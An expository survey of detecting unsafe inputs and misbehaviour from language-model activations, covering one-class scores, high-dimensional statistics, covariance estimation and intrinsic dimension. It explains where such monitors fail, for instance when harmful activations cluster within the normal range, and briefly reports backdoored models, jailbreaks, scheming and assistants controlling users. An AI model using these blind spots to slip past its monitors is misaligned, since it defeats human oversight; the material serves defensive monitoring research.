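# Anomaly detection in the high-dimensional activations of language models, and what sparsity contributes

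## What it means to detect anomalies in a model's activations

In statistics and machine learning, anomaly detection means finding observations that depart from a normal pattern. Banks use it on card payments and factories on sensor readings. Examples of anomalies are usually rare or do not exist yet, so the common approach is to fit a model to ordinary data and flag whatever fits that model badly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of anomaly detection to the nineteenth century.

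Researchers now apply anomaly detection to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The ordinary data are harmless conversations, the anomalies are misuse of the model or misbehaviour by it, and the measurements are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. These numbers form vectors with thousands of coordinates. Distances between such vectors tend to become nearly equal, and many classical methods do badly on them. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ask whether anomaly detection is statistically feasible in such a space. Their answer, that "there may indeed be hope", rests on sparsity, the claim that any one input activates only a few of the many features a model can represent.

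### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. It has about 1,500 coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B and about 4,100 in LLaMA3-8B.

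A 500-token prompt produces 16,000 activations in a model with 32 layers, so anyone building a detector has to choose which ones to use. Chen and colleagues use one per input, which in LLaMA3-8B comes from layer 25 at the last token of the model's response. They chose mid-to-late layers because they reasoned that safety-relevant features have emerged by then, but the vector has not yet become specialized for choosing the next word. They did not use detection results to tune the choice of layer.

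A detector that reads only one layer may miss a kind of anomaly that is clear at another. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that is calibrated on 200 clean examples and pools all layers. Its signal for jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) was concentrated in the early layers, and its signal for backdoors (behaviour that training has tied to a hidden trigger) was concentrated in the late ones.

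### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

One-class detection constructs a score s(x) from a sample of normal inputs alone. The score is higher for more unusual activations x, and the detector flags every input whose score exceeds a chosen threshold t. A flagged normal input is a false positive, and an unflagged anomaly is a miss.

Normal data are enough to set the threshold. One chooses a tolerable false positive rate α, scores some held-out normal inputs, and places t so that a share α of them lies above it:

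P( s(x) > t | x is normal ) = α

Ruff and colleagues define the ideal unflagged region as the smallest region of the space that contains a share 1 − α of normal inputs. Everything outside it has low probability density under the distribution of normal inputs. This method controls the rate of false positives but not the rate of missed anomalies, because it defines the region using only normal inputs.

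Two metrics summarise how well a detector performs on test data that includes anomalies. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate) is the share of anomalies the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of normal inputs.

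A detector can have a high AUROC but a low true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Suppose it scores 100 normal inputs and 20 harmful ones. Ten of the normal inputs are unusual but harmless, such as requests in a rare dialect, and score very high. Four harmful inputs score higher than these ten, and the other sixteen score below them but above the remaining ninety normal inputs. Of the 2,000 pairs of one harmful and one normal input, the harmful input scores higher in 4 × 100 + 16 × 90 = 1,840, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false positives falls among the scores of the ten unusual inputs, and only four of the twenty harmful inputs exceed it. The TPR at 5% FPR is therefore 20%.

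Something similar happens with real activations. Chen and colleagues tested a one-class support vector machine on several models. On LLaMA3-8B it had an AUROC of 0.841 and caught 18.5% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). On Ministral-8B its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.829, but it caught 69.4% at the same FPR. The catch rate is more relevant than the AUROC to anyone running a detector, and even a 5% FPR is high, since a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 50,000 false alarms.

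### The standard scores

Most one-class detectors for activations use one of five scores or a variant of one. Below, μ is the mean of the normal sample and C is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the data vary in each direction.

- Mahalanobis distance, s(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) ), is the distance from the mean with each direction rescaled by its spread. If normal data have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a step of length 1 counts as 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. Ranking inputs this way is the same as ranking them by their likelihood under a single Gaussian fitted to the normal data.
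- Gaussian mixture likelihood, s(x) = −log( π₁N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K) ), replaces the single Gaussian with K of them, weighted by π₁ to π_K. It suits normal data that fall into several clusters.
- Nearest-neighbour distance, s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖, is the distance to the k-th closest normal example, and presupposes no particular shape for the normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies it to the internal features of image networks, after scaling every vector to length 1.
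- The one-class support vector machine has s(x) = ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ carries the data into another space through a kernel (a measure of similarity between pairs of points). Fitting finds the plane in that space, with direction w and offset ρ, that separates most of the normal data from the origin by the widest margin. For the usual Gaussian kernel this comes to the same thing as drawing the smallest ball around the data, with some slack for stragglers.
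- Reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖², is what remains after an encoder E compresses the activation and a decoder D restores it, both fitted to normal data. Principal component analysis is the linear case: it keeps the directions of largest variance, and the score measures whatever lies outside them.

### Why do without examples of harm

If labelled examples of harm are available, a supervised linear probe is a simpler and stronger tool. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation x. It estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to labelled harmful and harmless inputs. *SALLIE* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, describes such a probe on the last token's activation at one layer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe reached AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993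 across six models, outperforming every one-class method they tried.

Attackers devise new jailbreaks and models develop new faults after the training set is complete. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how well monitors detect kinds of failure they weren't trained on. They trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out several known kinds of failure. They then tested the models on seven of those kinds, with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate. The version built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar sort and an average of 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds (the paper's headline figure of 39% includes the familiar sort in the average). Among the unfamiliar kinds, it caught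 82.7% of responses in which the assistant tries to control the user, 46.3% of jailbreaks, and none of the answers that contained insecure code.

An obvious reply is to train on more kinds of harm, and Feng and colleagues tried that too. For each test set they trained a guard model on the other six as well as the original data, and compared it with the pooled catches of guard models that had each received only one extra set. The combined training helped clearly on covert tool use and on scheming. On most of the other sets the two were about level, so variety in the training data was no dependable substitute for having the right examples. (These guard models are whole fine-tuned networks, so the numbers bear on supervised detection in general more than on linear probes.)

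The appeal of a one-class detector is that it doesn't rely on a list of harms, which could go out of date. But Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend such methods as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

### Estimation and separation

In their theory, Chen and colleagues distinguish two questions covered by the phrase "statistically feasible". The estimation question is whether one can learn the normal distribution, or a score based on it, from the available sample. This is a serious problem with 4,096 coordinates, since the covariance matrix alone has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The separation question is whether the inputs one wants to catch would score higher than normal ones even if one knew the normal distribution exactly. The answer depends on where the harmful inputs lie, so collecting more normal data cannot settle it.

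A two-dimensional example shows that a detector can estimate the normal distribution accurately and still miss harmful inputs. Let normal inputs follow a round Gaussian centred at the origin, with standard deviation 1 in each direction. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate its mean and covariance to within a percent or two. Now let harmful inputs form a tight cluster around the point (0.5, 0), with standard deviation 0.1 in each direction. A typical harmful input is at distance 0.5 from the origin, and about 88% of normal inputs are further out. The Mahalanobis distance therefore has an AUROC of about 0.125, far worse than guessing. A threshold set for a 5% FPR is at distance 2.45 and catches essentially no harmful inputs.

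Yet the two groups are easy to tell apart with labels. A disc of radius 0.25 around the harmful cluster contains about 96% of harmful inputs and under 3% of normal ones. The harmful inputs are concentrated in one region, but normal inputs are common there too. For the same reason, a supervised classifier's high AUROC shows that harmful and harmless activations differ, but not that the harmful ones are unusual.

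One-class methods fail in this way because of a usually unstated assumption about where anomalies lie. Ruff and colleagues point out that several of these methods, including the one-class support vector machine, are based on the assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. If they were, drawing the tightest possible boundary around the normal data would be right. But harmful inputs that share a topic or style are more likely to cluster, and the cluster can be anywhere.

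*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a cluster of this kind in two families of small models. The score is computed from the angle between a prompt's activation and the main direction of variation among 200 safe prompts. The angles had a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians for harmful prompts and 0.27 for normal ones. The harmful cluster lay on the large-angle side of the normal range in Qwen3.5-0.8B but on the small-angle side in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a rule that flags only large angles would have ranked the harmful prompts as the most normal. Llorente-Saguer flags unusually small angles as well as large ones, and gets an AUROC of at least 0.937 on all six model variants tested. This works because few normal prompts have such small angles, whereas the plane example has no such gap in the normal data.

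Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model onto their principal components and found that familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, fell mostly along a single line. Extreme flattery and attempts to control the user also fell along it, though neither was in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance improved on the guard model less for these than for types of failure further from the line. The researchers suggest that a network can collapse distinctions its training task does not require. A plot of a few components is weak evidence, because the groups could still differ in directions it omits.

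A poor AUROC alone does not show which of the two questions accounts for the failure. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when others did. They fitted most of their detectors only to trusted, correctly answered examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.932 for addition problems and 0.528, close to chance, for judging the sentiment of a text. They then computed the squared distance between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt and divided it by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. This suggests that poor separation was the main problem, but computing the ratio requires labelled examples of both kinds,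 not just normal data.

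## What high dimension does to densities and distances

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" goes back to Richard Bellman, who used it in 1961 for the difficulty of estimating functions of many variables. Researchers now use it for several other problems, and Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, complain that these are often "indiscriminately subsumed" under one name. Chen and colleagues cite that survey when they write that one-class methods are known to perform poorly on high-dimensional data. The distinction matters because some of these problems would rule out a whole class of detectors for activations, while others disappear with a sample of ordinary size.

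The problems are easiest to tell apart when each is worked out for both d = 4,096, the number of coordinates in a LLaMA3-8B activation, and d = 20, which represents data that vary in only a few directions. Unless a source is named, the numbers are calculated from standard formulas, and most assume independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1.

### Estimating a density of unknown shape

The most ambitious one-class detector would estimate the density of normal activations everywhere, with no assumption about its shape beyond smoothness. A kernel density estimate does this by counting the sample points within a distance h of x. A large h blurs the density, and if the density has b derivatives the resulting error is of order h^b. A small h leaves few points to count. The neighbourhood contains a share of the data of order h^d, so the random error is of order 1/√(n h^d) for a sample of size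 n. Choosing h to balance the two errors gives

error ≈ n^(−b/(2b+d))

up to a constant. No other method does better across all densities of that smoothness. Halving the error therefore takes 2^((2b+d)/b) times as much data. With b = 2, that is 2^12 at d = 20, or about four thousand times as much. At d = 4,096 it is 2^2050, a number with 618 digits.

In many dimensions, a neighbourhood has to be huge before it contains any data. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give the example of 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube of side 1 with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube needs a side of about 0.996 to contain ten of them. The side is 0.998 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.65 with 20, so even in 20 dimensions a "local" average covers about two thirds of the range of every coordinate.

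Chen and colleagues have about 206,000 safe examples per model. If four fifths of them are used to fit the detector, n is about 165,000, and the error formula gives 0.99 at d = 4,096, 0.37 at d = 20 and 0.008 at d = 1. These values leave out the constant, so they are meaningful only relative to each other. They suggest that reducing activations to 20 dimensions would improve the density estimate but still leave it poor. A practical detector has to assume more than smoothness, usually that the density has a particular shape, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of a few Gaussians.

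### Distances that become nearly equal

A nearest-neighbour score avoids estimating the density, but it depends on some points being near and others far. The difference between two independent draws from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them averages 2d and the distance is close to √(2d). This distance is about 6.2 at d = 20 and 90.5 at d = 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. The spread therefore falls from 16% of the distance to about 1%.

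The general result dates from 1999, when Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved it for a query point and a fixed number of data points. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let D_min and D_max be the distances to the nearest and the farthest. If for some constant p > 0

Var( D^p / E[D^p] ) → 0 as d → ∞

then for every ε > 0 the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min goes to 1. The proof is short. The condition forces each distance, divided by its typical size, towards 1, so the smallest and the largest of them go to 1 as well, and so does their ratio.

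In simulations by Beyer and colleagues with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. The ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in ten dimensions, and about 4 in 20 dimensions. Correlation between the coordinates does not by itself prevent this. Beyer and colleagues also built a data set in which each coordinate depends on the one before it and has a larger variance, and its distances behaved almost exactly like those of the independent uniform data.

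The condition fails, however, when the data have few degrees of freedom. Beyer and colleagues also generated points from only two random numbers, combined with different weights in each coordinate. These points lie on a plane, and the contrast between near and far stayed about the same as in two dimensions for up to 100 coordinates. The one real data set in their paper, colour histograms of about 13,500 images reduced to 64 coordinates, falls in between. For 85% of queries, more than half of the data lay over three times as far away as the nearest neighbour. That is much more contrast than 64 independent coordinates would leave, but Beyer and colleagues still thought it low enough to call for caution.

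A detector can work well even when the contrast is low, because an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a small relative difference can be large compared with the spread. In the Gaussian example, an input whose distance to a random normal point averages 95.5 instead of 90.5 is only 5% further away, but that is five standard deviations. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a tutorial that accompanies their survey, similarly note that a ranking of outliers may still be good when the scores look virtually identical, but that choosing a cut-off between such scores may be virtually impossible. That objection is serious if the cut-off has to be picked by eye in a mixed data set. It is much weaker in one-class detection, where the cut-off is a percentile of the scores of held-out normal inputs, because percentiles work just as well on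 a narrow range.

Early researchers often tried to restore the contrast by changing the distance function. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) studied the family (Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where p = 2 gives Euclidean distance, and presented evidence that values of p below 1 work better in high dimensions. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, point out that this work and that of Beyer and colleagues generally assumed that all the data come from a single distribution. If the data form several well-separated clusters, distances between clusters need not converge to the same value as distances within one, and a point's nearest neighbours then tend to belong to its own cluster, although the differences in distance among those neighbours may still mean little. Vandaele et al. (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, derive conditions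 under which the neighbours found in noisy data are still likely to be the true ones, even though the distances concentrate.

### The densest point of a Gaussian is not a typical one

Distance from the centre concentrates in the same way, which affects any score based on density. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the origin, but at d = 4,096 random draws are on average 64 away from it, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In practice, no draw comes close to the point of highest density.

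The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions falls with distance r from the origin as e^(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r^(d−1). Their product is proportional to the probability that a draw lands in the shell, and it peaks at r = √(d − 1). Nearly all draws fall in a region called the typical set, which for a high-dimensional Gaussian is a thin shell around an almost empty ball. At d = 4,096, the density at the origin is e^2048 times the density in the shell, yet the origin is about 90 standard deviations of r inside the shell. At d = 20, the density ratio is 22,000 and the origin is about six standard deviations inside.

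Mahalanobis distance gives the mean a score of zero, the most normal score possible. Suppose a malfunction reduces an activation's variance from 1 to 0.9 in every direction. Its squared distance from the mean is then about 3,686, whereas normal activations average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. This is 4.5 standard deviations below average, but a detector that flags only large distances would score the input as more normal than almost any other. Flagging distances that are too small as well as too large would catch it. Llorente-Saguer's detector applied an equivalent two-sided test to angles.

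In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful inputs clustered near the middle of the normal data. In 4,096 dimensions hardly any normal inputs lie near the middle, so a two-sided score would easily detect such a cluster. A harmful cluster can still go undetected within the shell itself, which has plenty of room for one.

Chen and colleagues describe their score, the distance to the nearest cluster centre in a reduced set of features, as a standard way to use the typical set. The score can flag activations that are unusually far from a centre but not ones that are unusually close to it, because an activation exactly at the centre scores zero even if normal activations are never found there.

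### Fitting a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 210 at d = 20 and 8.4 million at d = 4,096. In the larger case, 165,000 examples still provide about 80 numbers per entry, because each example contains 4,096 numbers.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the size of the error. If the true covariance is the identity, every direction has a variance of exactly 1. The variances along the principal axes of the sample covariance, its eigenvalues, spread out over the range

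(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

when d and n are both large. For d = 4,096 and n = 165,000 this is 0.71 to 1.34. For d = 20 it is 0.98 to 1.02. So the estimate at d = 4,096 is noticeably off, by up to about a third in the worst directions, but nowhere near useless. The identity matrix is not a special case here. Mahalanobis distance does not change under an invertible linear change of coordinates, so the same range applies to the ratio of estimated to true variance whatever the true covariance is.

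The loss is even smaller for detection. Errors in individual directions mostly average out when the score adds up 4,096 directions, and an overall inflation of the scores does no harm because the threshold moves too. We can measure the loss by comparing how far an anomaly raises the squared Mahalanobis distance with how much that distance fluctuates among normal inputs. Using the estimated covariance multiplies the ratio of the two by about √(1 − d/n), which is a loss of just over 1% with 165,000 examples.

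A detector could therefore fit a single Gaussian to full activations, and this worked fairly well in Chen and colleagues' tests. Without using sparsity, Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix had a mean AUROC of 0.893 across the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

If n falls to 5,000, the eigenvalues range from 0.009 to 3.6, and the factor √(1 − d/n) drops to 0.43. Below n = 4,096 the covariance matrix has no inverse, so Mahalanobis distance is undefined without some correction. This limits methods that divide the normal data into groups. Splitting 165,000 examples into 50 equal clusters leaves 3,300 in each, which would be ample in 20 dimensions but is too few to invert the matrix in 4,096. Chen and colleagues warn that covariances fitted to each cluster become ill-conditioned (unstable to invert) if there are too many clusters.

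### Noise from coordinates without a signal

Suppose the distribution of normal inputs is Gaussian and known exactly. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input is then a sum of d squared independent standard Gaussians. It has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is 90.5 at d = 4,096 and 6.3 at d = 20.

An anomaly that shifts the activation by δ standard deviations in some direction adds δ² to the mean of that sum. A threshold at a 5% false positive rate lies about 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the detector catches half of such anomalies when

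δ² ≈ 1.645 √(2d)

By this formula, the shift must be about 12 standard deviations at d = 4,096 and 3.2 at d = 20, though the second figure is closer to 3.5 without the Gaussian approximation to the sum. If we knew the direction of the shift and measured only along it, 1.645 standard deviations would be enough in either case.

Suppose an anomaly shifts only one coordinate by 5 standard deviations. It would be obvious in a plot of that coordinate. A test based on squared distance that wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs detects the anomaly about 88% of the time in 20 dimensions, but only about 9% of the time in 4,096 dimensions. The other 4,095 coordinates add only random fluctuations, which hide the 25 units that the anomaly adds to the squared distance.

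More normal data would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. Density and covariance estimation relate to the earlier estimation question, and accumulated noise relates to the separation question. Accumulated noise also matters for the choice of score, because tests designed for shifts in a few coordinates are much less affected by it.

### More coordinates can also help

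The formula for accumulated noise assumes that the length of the shift stays fixed as d grows. If every new coordinate carries some of the anomaly, the anomaly instead becomes easier to detect as d grows. Zimek and colleagues base their reply to the usual account of high dimensions on this point, writing that concentration "per se is not the main problem" and that a point which deviates in every attribute stands out more as attributes are added.

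In one of their simulations, they draw 100,000 points from a standard Gaussian and place one outlier at 2 standard deviations in every coordinate. The outlier's squared distance from the centre is 4d, while the squared distances of normal points average d with a standard deviation of √(2d). The outlier is therefore 9.5 standard deviations above the normal average at d = 20 and 136 above it at d = 4,096. Even a slight deviation can be detected if it occurs in every coordinate. The 12-standard-deviation shift that a detector catches half the time at d = 4,096 is only 0.19 standard deviations per coordinate when spread evenly.

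Zimek and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting outliers in high dimension to irrelevant attributes, meaning coordinates in which the outlier looks like everything else. They fix the dimension at 100 and vary how many coordinates are relevant. The outlier sits at 2 standard deviations in the relevant coordinates and takes random normal values in the rest. They score it with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours, and find that irrelevant coordinates can mask it. If the score is instead the squared distance from the mean, each relevant coordinate adds 4, while an irrelevant one adds 1 on average. At a 5% false positive rate, catching half of such outliers then takes about 4 relevant coordinates out of 20, 8 out of 100, or 50 out of 4,096. The required number grows with √d while the required share shrinks,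 so whether squared distance detects an anomaly depends on how many coordinates the anomaly affects.

Houle and colleagues had already separated the two problems in 2010 and complained that many publications confuse them. They generated clustered data with up to 640 coordinates. In one series every coordinate helped to distinguish the clusters, and in another only the first ten did. In both series, adding coordinates increased the distance to the nearest point much faster than the gap between the nearest and farthest points. A loss of contrast is therefore poor evidence that a detector will fail, because it also occurs when every coordinate is informative.

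Irrelevant coordinates are hard to identify and discard, because relevance depends on the anomaly and a one-class detector is trained without examples of anomalies. Zimek and colleagues stress that different attributes may matter for different outliers. They also expect a single reduction of the whole data set, for instance by principal component analysis, to typically fail.

Searching for a revealing subset of coordinates separately for each input can produce false alarms. There are 2^d subsets, and with enough to choose from, any input looks strange in at least one. Zimek and colleagues calculate that a normal point with 1,000 independent coordinates has a 6.7% chance of staying within 3 standard deviations in all of them. The chance is 95% for 20 coordinates and about 1 in 65,000 for 4,096. They advise choosing a few candidate subsets without looking at the point to be judged.

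### An early remedy in image classifiers

Ghosal and colleagues took the same approach with image classifiers, using a definition of relevance that needs no examples of anomalies. Their detector flags images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. A standard classifier computes a feature vector h(x) for each image and scores class c by a weighted sum over all m features. They instead train the network with only the s largest terms of that sum, and treat the features in those terms as relevant for that image and class. After training, they use the k-th nearest-neighbour distance as the anomaly score, again with vectors scaled to length 1.

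The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data and six other image collections as anomalies. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score detected 52.8% of the anomalies and the new method 68.8%. (Ghosal and colleagues report the share of anomalies missed; the detection rates here are 100% minus that share.) The AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.908. When CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, was the normal data and CIFAR-100 supplied the anomalies, the two sets were much more alike, and the detection rate rose from 41.7% to 49.9%. The same training also raised the detection rate of Mahalanobis distance, from 55.5% to 65.3% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data but only from 43.1% to 45.0% with CIFAR-100.

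Choosing the features by relevance mattered a good deal, as a comparison on CIFAR-100 shows:

| Features kept in training | Anomalies caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 0.853 |
| A random quarter | 57.8% | 0.850 |
| The least relevant quarter | 36.0% | 0.808 |
| The most relevant quarter | 68.8% | 0.908 |

Keeping a quarter of the 342 features also worked best of the shares tried. Performance was worse at 5%, presumably because too little information remained.

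Ghosal and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about the gap in estimated density between normal and anomalous regions. If Δ(m) is the true gap with m features and N the number of training examples, the average estimated gap is at least

Δ(m) − O( (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2) )

The term Δ(m) concerns the separation question and the other terms concern the estimation question, so dropping features reduces the estimation error but may also shrink the true gap. The formula is less convincing as an explanation of the experiment. With k = 20 and N = 50,000, the term (k/N)^(1/m) is 0.98 for 342 features and 0.91 for a quarter of them, a small improvement compared with the measured one. The distance at test time also uses the whole feature vector. The gain may therefore come more from how training reshapes the features than from working in fewer dimensions.

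The method is a precursor to sparse detectors for language models, but it cannot be applied directly. It retrains the monitored network and uses class labels to determine relevance, and a collection of harmless conversations has no such labels.

### Which difficulties real activations might escape

Most of these calculations assume that the data spread out equally in all 4,096 directions. If the variances differ, with values λ₁ to λ_d along the principal axes, the squared distance between two Gaussian draws fluctuates as if there were only

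r = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

equally important directions. With equal variances r = d. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i, and they show that distances still concentrate as d grows. But they do so very slowly, since r is only about 48 at d = 4,096. A theorem about infinite dimension can hold for a data set and still tell one little about it at the dimension it actually has. For activations, concentration is therefore a question about measured variances, and the nominal dimension cannot settle it. Data that fall into separate clusters escape part of it too, for the reason Houle and colleagues give.

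The rate for density estimation is also a worst case over smooth densities that fill the whole space. If activations lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, a method that adapts to the surface can achieve the rate for the surface's dimension. The figures for d = 20 show that this dimension would have to be very small before we could comfortably estimate the density without assuming its shape.

Uneven variances help much less with accumulated noise, at least with Mahalanobis distance, which rescales every direction to variance 1. A direction with almost no variation then counts as much as the one with the most, and all 4,096 directions add noise again. Euclidean distance keeps the benefit of a small r but barely changes with shifts along low-variance directions, where a movement of many standard deviations may be tiny in absolute terms. Dropping the low-variance directions before computing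 the Mahalanobis distance reduces the noise but risks discarding the only directions in which an anomaly would have shown.

Covariance estimates from real data are likely to be worse than the Marchenko–Pastur range suggests, because that range assumes independent examples without extreme values. Prompts taken from the same few benchmarks resemble each other, which makes the sample effectively smaller, and a few coordinates with very large values can distort the estimated variances. Even with an accurate covariance, a Gaussian may fit the data poorly. If normal activations form several clusters, a single Gaussian assigns high density to the space between them, where there may be no normal activations.

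## How many dimensions activations use

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Whether this makes detection easier depends partly on the definition of "dimension", because the usual measures can differ by a factor of thousands on the same data.

### Counting directions by variance

Principal component analysis sorts directions by variance, from λ₁ down to λ_d. Chen and colleagues define d90 as the smallest k for which

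(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.9

Another measure is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², called r in the earlier discussion of distances. If all variances are equal, the participation ratio is d and d90 is 0.9d. If they are uneven, the two can differ greatly. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 4, while d90 is 801. Both measure linear effective dimension, since they depend only on the covariance matrix.

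Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the data, even if the data follow a curved surface. Consider the curve

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t)

where t is uniform between 0 and 2π. A single number fixes the point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so the participation ratio is 4,096 and d90 is 3,687. Judged by its covariance matrix, this curve looks the same as a round Gaussian that fills the whole space. The opposite disagreement is possible too. A Gaussian with one huge variance and 4,095 tiny ones has a d90 of 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 4,096.

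Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from distances to nearest neighbours. If the points around a given point fill D dimensions evenly, the number within a distance R grows as R^D, so the logarithm of the ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest averages 1/D. The TwoNN estimator measures this average and inverts it. If the second neighbour is typically 5% further away than the first, the estimate is about 20. In 4,096 dimensions, the gap would be only 0.024%. A related estimator, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

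These estimators need a dense sample. For 300 random points on the curve above, most distances are about 64, including those between nearest neighbours, so TwoNN would give a high dimension even though the curve is one-dimensional.

### A few huge coordinates

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, collected the activations of individual words in 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They computed the share of principal components needed to explain 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, this share fell gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, where very few components explained even 95% of the variance, and rose again in the last layers.

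The collapse coincided with unusually large coordinate values. The largest absolute value in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Coordinates that regularly take such large values are called outlier dimensions. Individual values thousands of times larger than normal are called massive activations, and they mostly occur on a few tokens, especially the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they begin at a single layer, where the first token's activation grows abruptly and becomes nearly the same for every input.

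A single coordinate with very high variance can make activations appear almost one-dimensional. Suppose a model has 1,536 coordinates, and one of them has the value 8,000 on 1% of the sampled tokens and is near zero on the rest. The other 1,535 coordinates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5. The outlier coordinate then has a variance of about 634,000, while the others have a combined variance of about 38,000, so d90 is 1 and the participation ratio is 1.1. Without the outlier coordinate, d90 would be 1,382.

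Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a version of this for the tokens of a single prompt. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, and for more if the other activations point partly the same way as the first. In a 500-token prompt whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, the bound is 95%. They also tested LLaMA3 8B using an entropy measure that is near zero when one direction dominates. When they removed the update that makes the first activation so long, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

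The Llama family collapses in this experiment but not in Li and Subramani's, probably because the samples differed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the special token that Llama places before every text, whereas Li and Subramani sampled only words. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no such token by default, so the first word of a sentence may have taken on its role and been included in the sample.

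A detector that reads only the last token of each response, as Chen and colleagues' does, excludes the first token and so can avoid this collapse. A large value that is the same for every input is also harmless, because subtracting the mean removes it. But if an outlier coordinate varies between inputs, it dominates Euclidean distance. Distances then no longer concentrate, but the nearest neighbour is just the input with the most similar value in that coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 is a simple remedy, which Chen and colleagues applied before fitting their Gaussian mixtures and one-class support vector machines.

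### Estimates from nearest neighbours

Published estimates of intrinsic dimension are far lower than the number of coordinates in the activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak TwoNN estimate of about 19 to 22 in each of six models, whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last-token activations of Wikipedia passages, using five samples of 10,000 passages per model. The estimate peaked in the middle layers of every model and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

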